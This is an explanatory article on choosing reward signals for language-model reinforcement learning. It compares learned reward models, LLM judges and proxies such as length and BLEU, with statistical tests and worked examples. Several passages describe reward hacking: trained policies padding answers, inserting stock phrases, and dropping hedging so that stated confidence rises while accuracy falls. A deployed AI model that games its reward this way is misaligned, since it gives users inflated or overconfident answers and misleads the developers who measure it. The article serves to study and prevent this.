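# Using a judge model's outputs as the reward when a learned reward model underperforms

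## What a reward signal does, and the two ways to get one from a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning late in training, once the model can predict text and follow instructions. A program can compute the reward for some tasks, for instance by comparing the last line of a solution with an answer key. No such program exists for much of what people ask of a language model, such as explanations or advice, so the reward usually has to come from another model.

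There are two common ways to get a reward signal from a model. Developers can fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it gives any new response a single score. Or they can use a language model as a judge, giving it the response and instructions for assessing it. Both are proxies for what the developers want, and training amplifies the errors of either.

### From a score to a changed model

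Each training step starts with a prompt from a dataset. The model being trained, called the policy, generates one or more responses, and each response gets a reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's numerical parameters, which changes the probabilities of its responses. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes this update as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable and a number for how good the response was. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The reward normally arrives once, for the whole response, so a long answer with one bad paragraph still gets a single number.

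The loop contains no other information about quality. If the reward happens to rise with every exclamation mark, the policy will learn to write exclamation marks. For this reason developers often limit how far the policy may move from where it began. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response sampled from the policy $\pi$, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero while the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that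 the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that distance.

The penalty matters more with a reward model than with an answer key. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward model learns from responses that resemble the reference model's, and the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate. An answer key's accuracy doesn't depend on how close the policy stays to the reference model, and researchers who train on one often set $\beta$ to zero. *AgentMath* (2025), a system for mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the penalty. The penalty also matters with a judge, because a judge is a learned model too and is not guaranteed to be accurate on responses unlike those in its training.

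A raw reward also needs something to compare it with, since 0.7 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The quantity that drives the update is therefore the advantage, roughly how much better the response did than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the expectation from the policy's own samples. It draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), scores them all, and computes for response $i$

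$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes responses with rewards above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every response in a group has the same reward, that group contributes nothing. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, typically trains a second model of comparable size to predict the expected reward, which GRPO doesn't need.

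Under this formula, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. Eight responses with scores between 0.90 and 0.92 therefore change the policy just as strongly as eight with the same relative spacing between 0.1 and 0.9. If the narrow spread is only noise in the reward, that noise still updates the policy at full strength.

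Liu and colleagues make a related objection, that the division gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group that splits 7–1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's standard deviation is 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so the division triples the advantages in the 7–1 group but only doubles them in an evenly split one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If $p$ is the policy's chance of answering a question correctly, then with large groups GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, and the slope of that function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is steepest near 0 and 1.

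Liu and colleagues propose a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that keeps $r_i - \mathrm{mean}$ but drops the division. It also drops a normalization by response length, which penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones. In their experiments, this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. The gain in accuracy can be slight. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for the standard formula, a difference about the size of the gap between runs. The choice probably matters more with graded rewards than with right-or-wrong scores, because without the division a group of near-identical scores produces a near-zero update.

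### Reward models: scores fitted to comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade either of them. A rater who could not defend a 7.3 over an 8.1, to take an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), may have no doubt about which of two answers is more accurate. Preference data therefore usually consist of a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

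$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

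For a single pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. This is logistic regression on the difference in scores.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt, would therefore leave every predicted probability unchanged. This means a score of 3.1 is not evidence that a response is good, and a response that scores 3.1 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2.4 on another. GRPO handles this well because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant specific to the prompt. *DeepSeekMath* cites as an advantage of GRPO that it compares responses within a group, which matches how reward models are trained on comparisons.

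Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the chosen response the higher score in held-out pairs. These are pairs whose prompts were not used to fit or select the model. Random guessing would score 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the margin between the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5. It also covers only the kinds of responses in the dataset, which may differ from what the policy produces later.

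### Judges, and training on AI feedback

A judge needs no fitting, though developers sometimes fine-tune one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the forms that are still in use. In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, which they call single answer grading, it scores or labels one answer. Either form can include a reference solution. On mathematics, adding one reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 with the default prompt to 3 of 20.

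Pointwise judging is more convenient for training because it needs one call per response and returns a score that can go straight into the advantage formula. Judging every pair once would take 28 calls for a GRPO group of 8 responses and 2,016 for a group of 64. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts are sensitive to the order of the answers. On deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after a swap in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Those models are long out of date, but the remedy of judging each pair in both orders still doubles the number of calls.

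The same test works for a pointwise judge as for a reward model. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies it on eight benchmarks, checking whether the judge scores the preferred response higher than the other. Pairwise accuracy can therefore compare a reward model, a judge and a crude rule on one scale. A perfect score is not a sensible target, since people disagree too. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences a little over 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

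Fitted reward models have tended to be more accurate than judges when preference data are plentiful and resemble the prompts being scored. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) tested a judge built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 68% of held-out pairs when it reasoned before answering. Reward models fitted to the same dataset were right on 73 to 74%, but that dataset has 61,000 pairs, far more than many teams have. Lambert, writing in September 2026, still describes judges as tending to trail reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

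Training on a model's verdicts goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used them to replace human labels for harmlessness. The researchers showed a language model two responses to a harmful prompt along with a written principle, and read off the probabilities it gave to the options (A) and (B). They used those probabilities as targets for a reward model, which they trained on about 183,000 such comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Fractional targets worked much better than targets of 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning close to how often the model was actually right. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 improved the results.

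*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) compared AI labels with human labels directly. On summarization, human raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 71% of the time with AI labels and 73% with human labels. When raters compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred them equally often. Lee and colleagues also worried that a reward model fitted to the early policy's responses becomes less accurate as the policy changes, so in one variant they dropped it and took the reward from the judge's token probabilities.

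### Overoptimization

More training against a reward is not always better, whatever supplies the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its score as the truth, which makes it the gold evaluator. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, fitted other reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) to those labels, and optimized policies against the fitted models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the reward from the fitted models kept rising. Overoptimization is the name for this pattern, including cases where the gold score only stalls. With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the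 runs. In their setting, a KL penalty helped about as much as stopping early. Bai and colleagues saw overoptimization in practice, when policies trained for too long began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

How far a policy can usefully be optimized against a reward model depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance that the developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving the policy further adds risk but no gain. Because of the logarithm, more data raises the maximum gain only slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by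 about a quarter. The bound covers only what a policy can gain from the comparisons alone, so it doesn't apply to a judge that was never fitted to them.

### The decision

Suppose a team wants to improve a model that answers technical questions. The team has 3,000 pairs of answers in which its staff marked the better one. It trains a reward model on 2,500 pairs and tests it on the other 500, where the reward model picks the answer the staff preferred 58% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matches the staff's choice 59% of the time.

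This result would not be unusual. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and this team used 2,500. (Their models were of the GPT-3 generation, so the threshold may be different today.) Even with more data, a reward model does not always do much better than the longer-answer rule. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets on which the rule was right 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, and standard reward models 61.5%, 70% and 80%. The smallest gap, about six points, was on a dataset of some 19,600 human comparisons.

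They also trained policies with a reward based only on length. On that same dataset, the length-trained policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on the reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-trained policy was one percentage point ahead. The raters were language models, which may favor longer answers, so that preference could partly explain the similar results. Even so, the results give the team good reason to fear that its reward model would mostly train the policy to write longer answers.

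The team could collect more pairs and try again. It could also set the reward model aside, have a judge label each answer "correct" or "incorrect", and use the probability that the judge puts on "correct" as the reward. An off-the-shelf judge would not need to be fitted to the 3,000 pairs, so the team could use them to test it. The team must decide whether that probability is a sound enough signal to train on, and what it must check before and during the run to find out.

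## Testing a learned reward model against simpler proxies

The one-point gap in the example above, 58% for the reward model against 59% for the longer-answer rule, is not enough reason to drop the reward model. With 500 test pairs, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the pairs may not resemble what the policy will write. A more careful test takes far fewer resources than a failed training run. A reward model that passes may still lead to a bad run, because validation accuracy predicts training outcomes only loosely, but there is little reason to train on one that is no more accurate than the longer-answer rule.

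### Setting up the test

The first step is to split the data by prompt, so that all pairs with the same prompt are in either the fitting set or the test set. If the fitting set contains one pair of answers to a question and the test set contains another, the reward model can score well by memorizing which answer was bad. Near-duplicate prompts and prompts that share a source document cause the same problem. *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (Thorne, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) had several reading-comprehension questions for each passage, so it held out whole passages. Its test set had 950 comparisons from 123 passages. Comparisons from the same passage are not independent, so these carry less information than 950 comparisons from separate passages would. Resampling whole passages or whole prompts, instead of single comparisons,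 gives a realistic margin of error.

Next, the team should sample responses from the policy before training starts, have the same staff compare them, and add those pairs to the test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, the language model that the developers turned into a reward model. On pairs from a mixture of models, some of the measured accuracy may therefore come from recognizing a familiar style, which does not help during training because every candidate comes from the policy. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has a design worth copying. It reserved 1,000 prompts that appeared in none of the preference pairs, sampled eight responses to each from one model, and had every method choose from the same eight. It then measured each method's gain over picking a response at random.

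The team should fix the baselines before anyone looks at the test results, since the best of many variants will look good by luck. Five are enough for most purposes:

- Random choice.
- Length. The usual rule picks the longer response, but the fitting pairs should decide the direction.
- Word overlap, for instance the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the response.
- Embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the rule picks the response whose numbers lie closer to the reference's (or to the prompt's, if there is no reference).
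- An untuned judge with a fixed prompt, which sees each pair in both orders if it judges pairwise.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts other surface features that reward models exploit: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. A logistic regression on all these counts, fitted to the same pairs as the reward model, is a stronger baseline than any single count.

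Every method then scores the same test pairs, with a tie counting as half right, and the team records the result for each pair as well as the totals. Accuracy is hard to interpret without baselines. Thorne and colleagues compared four versions of their reward model and got between 62% and 71%, but they didn't include a simple rule in the comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the 71% came from something like question length.

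### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers. A reward model and the longer-answer rule both score 500 test pairs, each with a different prompt.

| | Length right | Length wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model right | 225 | 95 | 320 |
| Reward model wrong | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Total | 305 | 195 | 500 |

The reward model is right on 64% of pairs and length on 61%. The 325 pairs on which both are right or both are wrong add nothing to the difference, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the other 175. Write $b = 95$ for the pairs that only the reward model gets right, $c = 80$ for those that only length gets right, and $n = 500$. Then

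$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.030, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.0264$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The 95% interval, $d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, runs from about −2.2 to 8.2 points. It includes zero, so the test has not shown that the reward model wins. If each of the 175 pairs were a coin flip between the two methods, a split at least this uneven would turn up more than a quarter of the time. (Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give a wider interval, −3.0 to 9.0.)

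How many pairs would be enough? If the true difference is 3 points and the two methods keep disagreeing on a share $q = 0.35$ of pairs, the number needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2} \approx 3{,}050$$

This sample size gives 80% power, meaning that four such tests in five would detect the difference, but it is more than the 3,000 pairs that the team in the running example has in total. Cross-validation makes better use of a small collection by letting the team test on every pair. The team splits the prompts into five parts, fits a reward model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. The five reward models share much of their training data, so the resulting interval will be somewhat too narrow.

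Failing to show that the reward model is better than length does not show that it has no advantage. The interval in the example runs from 2 points worse than length to 8 points better. To conclude that the reward model has no useful advantage, the team must first choose the smallest lead that would matter, then find that the whole interval lies below it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind to check whether reducing the biases of five reward models had lowered their accuracy on a benchmark by more than 5 points, roughly the spread among the five best models on its leaderboard. Average accuracy went from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction, and the test ruled out a fall of 5 points.

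With the same 5-point margin, the invented example is inconclusive in both directions because its interval reaches 8.2, so it makes sense to collect more test pairs. For the team that measured 58% against 59%, if the two methods also disagree on 35% of pairs, the interval for the reward model's lead is −6.2 to 4.2, which rules out a lead of 5 points.

The table's columns show that the reward model favors longer answers but also picks up something about quality that length misses. The overall difference hides this. The reward model is right on 49% of the 195 pairs where the staff preferred the shorter answer and 74% of the 305 where they preferred the longer one. If it picked the longer answer at a fixed rate regardless of quality, those percentages would add up to 100, but they add up to about 122. If both kinds of pair counted equally, the reward model would be right 61% of the time, compared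 with 50% for always picking the longer answer.

The second comparison arguably matters more for training. The length rule does well overall because the answers staff prefer happen to be longer more often than not, and a policy can break that correlation by learning to pad every answer. The team should report both comparisons and note that, with 195 pairs, the 49% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

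### Why reward models lose

One reason is that the labels are noisy, which caps the accuracy any method can reach. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who considers each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. Suppose every pair has a clearly better answer that a careful rater would always find. A method that identifies the better answer with probability $a$ will then agree with the labels at a rate of

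$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.7$, a perfect method scores 85%, and a method that is actually correct 75% of the time scores 67.5%. Gaps between methods shrink by the same factor, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 7. Since label noise doesn't change how often two methods disagree, detecting that lead takes about twice as many pairs as with clean labels.

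The team can estimate $\eta$ by having two people label the same few hundred pairs. Under this model, they agree at a rate $A = (1+\eta^2)/2$, so $\eta = \sqrt{2A-1}$. Agreement of 75% implies a ceiling of about 85%, and agreement of 65% implies about 77%. Real lapses are not as random as coin flips. If hurried raters tend to pick the longer answer, for example, their errors raise the measured accuracy of the length rule and train the reward model to favor longer answers too.

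Agreement between annotators in well-known datasets is often modest. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two datasets of human preferences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Estimates of outright labeling error vary much more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP.

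The two largest figures probably overstate the errors. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were random mistakes, a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of them, yet an ordinary reward model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) agreed with 72%. Many flagged labels may be hard to predict rather than wrong. Pan and colleagues' count of 321,600 items for HH-RLHF is also exactly twice the number of pairs in its training set, which suggests that the tool assessed each response separately.

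Noise in the training labels does less damage than noise in the test labels, because a reward model can average over many examples. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured. This helps little when a team has few pairs, which is the second common reason a learned reward model loses to a simpler proxy. The team can check for this with a learning curve, by fitting the reward model to a quarter of its pairs, then half, then all of them, and seeing whether test accuracy is still rising.

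A reward model may also do well on the dataset and badly on the policy's own responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved that no statistic from a fixed test set can distinguish a correction to a biased reward that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made the policy worse, even when the true quality of every test response is known. Their proof constructs four cases that are identical on the test set and differ only in the policy at the start of training, yet the same correction helps in some and does harm in others. This result is the main argument for including the policy's own responses in the test.

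### Length as a shortcut

The remaining reason is that a reward model can learn an easy pattern instead of the one its developers wanted. The classic evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models from 2023 with proximal policy optimization. Their three datasets covered general questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels derived from upvotes (Stack), and conversations with synthetic labels (RLCD). Training against a standard reward model lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

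To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, "A Long Way to Go" sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the policy before and after training within each bin. Any gain inside a bin must come from something other than length. Those gains made up 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit. A stronger KL penalty raised the WebGPT figure only to 15%.

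The policies that Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone, which did about as well as those trained on reward models, had a reward of

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which peaks at a target length $L$ (156 tokens for WebGPT). A taste for longer answers among the raters probably does not fully explain why these policies did well. Choosing the longest of eight samples from the untrained WebGPT model gave answers of 141 tokens on average, and these beat the model's ordinary answers only 48% of the time. The length-trained policy wrote shorter answers, 118 tokens on average, and won 56% of the time. Without a KL penalty, its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to become longer. A crude reward can apparently produce some real improvement when a penalty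 keeps the policy close to a good starting point, and this makes an improved win rate weak evidence for the reward model behind it.

They also examined how the reward models came to depend on length. For each training pair, they measured the model's confidence as the preferred response's score minus the other's, averaged over all passes through the data after the first. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the reward model had learned little from them. In most high-confidence pairs, the preferred response was longer. Where the model was confidently wrong, the preferred response was usually shorter. A fairly small set of easy, length-consistent pairs seems to have shaped the scores for everything else. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

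### What later work found

Newer reward models depend less on length. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts and picked the longest 31% of the time, compared with about 20% for a method that ignored length. The correlation between length and score was 0.31.

Some developers have overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues took grade-school math problems and had a language model write a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model performed at chance when both answers were concise, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, did worse when the correct answer was long. The data should therefore determine whether the length baseline picks the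 longer or the shorter answer. Other shortcuts remain. When a correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed no such decline. The penalty probably led the policy to drop hedging, which takes words and which reward models tend to score low, so removing it was the easiest way to shorten an answer. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found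 that none reported enough to rule out a shift of this kind.

One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers on a set of general instructions, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within prompts.

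If simple features predict preferences so well, why not give them to the reward model directly? Oprea and Bâra tried this on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. They added four features to the text: length, a toxicity score, an indicator for refusals, and the similarity between prompt and response. The score was

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y) + \phi^{\top} f(x,y) + \psi^{\top}\big(h(x,y) \odot f(x,y)\big)$$

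where $h$ is the language model's numerical representation of the text, $f$ holds the four features, and the last term lets the two interact. All ten models they tried improved, by 7 to 11 points of pairwise accuracy. The best went from 72% to 83%. Adding one feature at a time to that model gave 78% with toxicity, 77% with similarity, 75% with length and 74% with refusals.

These gains are hard to explain, because the features barely differ between preferred and rejected responses. Average lengths were 956 and 940 characters, and refusal rates and similarity distributions were almost the same. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gains to the features in combination, but their ablation only partly supports this. The four separate gains add up to 16 points and the joint gain is 11, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce one another. They may still interact with the text. The study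 didn't include a baseline with the four features and no text, which would have helped to settle this.

A policy can easily change the explicit features in a simple reward formula, and each change directly affects the reward. Higher accuracy on a fixed dataset therefore does not make such a formula safer to train on.

### Repairs worth trying first

Cleaner labels improve both the reward model and the test of it, and the cheapest way to get them is often to give labelers better instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), clearer instructions raised the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness from 61% to 75%. But *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreements that come from inattention or vague guidelines from those that reflect the raters' own beliefs and experiences, which no instructions will remove.

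Labeling each pair several times also helps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and excluded the pair from training if those three still differed widely. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), discarded about half of all annotations and reached a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness, although keeping only annotations that agree necessarily raises measured agreement somewhat. Agreement between annotators can also indicate how strong a preference is. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model that used agreement this way gained 3 points on a benchmark and matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. Using response times instead of agreement helped little.

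Automatic cleaning is cheaper but less predictable. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods on four datasets. The most reliable one had six public reward models vote on each pair and removed the pair if a majority disagreed with its label. Removing pairs worked better than reversing their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, policies had an average gold score of 6.3 when trained on the uncleaned data, 8.5 with removal, and 3.2 with reversal. Many of the suspect pairs had vague prompts and two poor answers, so neither label was useful. The size of the gain may not carry over, because Yeh and Li trained policies directly on the pairs, without first training a reward model, and their gold evaluator was a reward model that may share the biases of the six voting models.

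A team should never clean its test set by deleting the pairs on which reward models disagree with people, because that would make any reward model look better. Instead, people who can't see the models' scores should recheck the test labels.

A small, carefully checked set of labels can also correct a larger noisy one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate for each response the probability $\mu$ that a good rating was recorded as bad and the probability $\nu$ of the reverse, using the checked labels as a guide. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the losses for a good and a bad label, a response with a recorded "good" contributes

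$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If the estimates are right, this equals, on average, the loss the true label would give. When the labels are close to coin flips, the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the estimates have large effects. The method needs good-or-bad ratings of single responses, so a team with only preference pairs would have to adapt it.

The second repair is to add pairs of the policy's responses to prompts outside the test set to the fitting data. This directly addresses the shift between the dataset's responses and the policy's, and most teams can afford a few hundred pairs. The pairs go out of date as the policy changes, so a long run may need a new batch partway through.

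Balancing the data by length comes third because it discards data and can lower accuracy. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until, for each difference in length, the preferred response was the shorter one as often as the longer one. On Stack, this removed the correlation with length and lowered accuracy from 70% to 62%, yet the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers and beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved and the policy got worse. Another option, which discards no data, is to add pairs whose rejected response is a good answer to a different question. This reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but it improved the final policy only on Stack.

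Some results suggest that further repair will not be enough. After balancing, the WebGPT reward model was right on only 52.6% of pairs, so it had learned little besides length. Repair is also unlikely to be enough if accuracy stays at or below 50% on pairs where the shorter answer is better, or if the learning curve flattens well below the ceiling implied by the raters' agreement. If accuracy is already near that ceiling, the reward model has little left to learn from these labels, and only better labels or a different question for the raters could improve it. If accuracy rises on the old pairs but not on the policy's own responses, the repair has not made the model more accurate on the responses that training will reward.

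## The alternatives when the reward model does not win

If repairs don't lift the reward model above the simple rules, the team needs another training signal. The cheapest option is the rule that matched or beat the reward model. Most of the others use a judge in some form and differ in how many labels they need, how much each score costs, and which faults in a response they can detect.

### The proxy itself as the reward

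A proxy that ranks existing responses well may still be unsafe to train on. If the proxy is length, for example, a policy can raise its score just by padding its responses. It therefore helps to consider, before training, what a response with the maximum score would look like.

Overlap with a reference answer is harder to inflate. The best-known measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

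$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,\big(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the response and the reference. Each sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching phrase doesn't help. Padding lowers the four shares, and the first factor penalizes responses that are too short. A copy of the reference gets the maximum score.

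The reference also limits what the policy can learn. An answer better than the reference scores lower than a copy of it, and a correct answer in different words may score poorly. Some serious errors barely change the score. If a 50-word answer copies the reference except for one word near the middle, say "increases" instead of "decreases", its BLEU is still about 0.95.

Even so, BLEU can work surprisingly well. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 900 pairs of chatbot responses that users had compared, using references written by language models. BLEU with five references matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for picking the longer response. With a single reference, BLEU matched over 72% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote the reference, but 60.9% when a very small model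 did, which is worse than picking the longer response. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's BLEU was lowest. They compared the results with those from training on the 8-billion-parameter reward model, training on random rewards, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to reproduce the references. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, all graded by a language model.

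| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama, and it was up to 48 times faster to compute. On Llama, supervised fine-tuning beat both. It is also simpler than reinforcement learning, which makes it a sensible first choice for a team with good reference answers. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen policies without knowing which policy wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so the lower one is compatible with the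 BLEU-trained policy being slightly worse.

Embedding similarity also uses the reference but depends less on exact wording. The workshop paper *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning* (Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted distance between the embeddings of the reference and the generated answer as its reward. This matched training on the true reward on one reasoning task, which is thin evidence. Embeddings that place texts on the same topic close together may also miss a reversed claim, as BLEU does.

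A third way to use the reference answer is to train the policy to give it a higher probability, which requires no comparison of texts. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this method matched or beat training with a verifier on several knowledge and mathematics benchmarks and took less computation. It probably suits short answers best, since a long one has too many acceptable phrasings.

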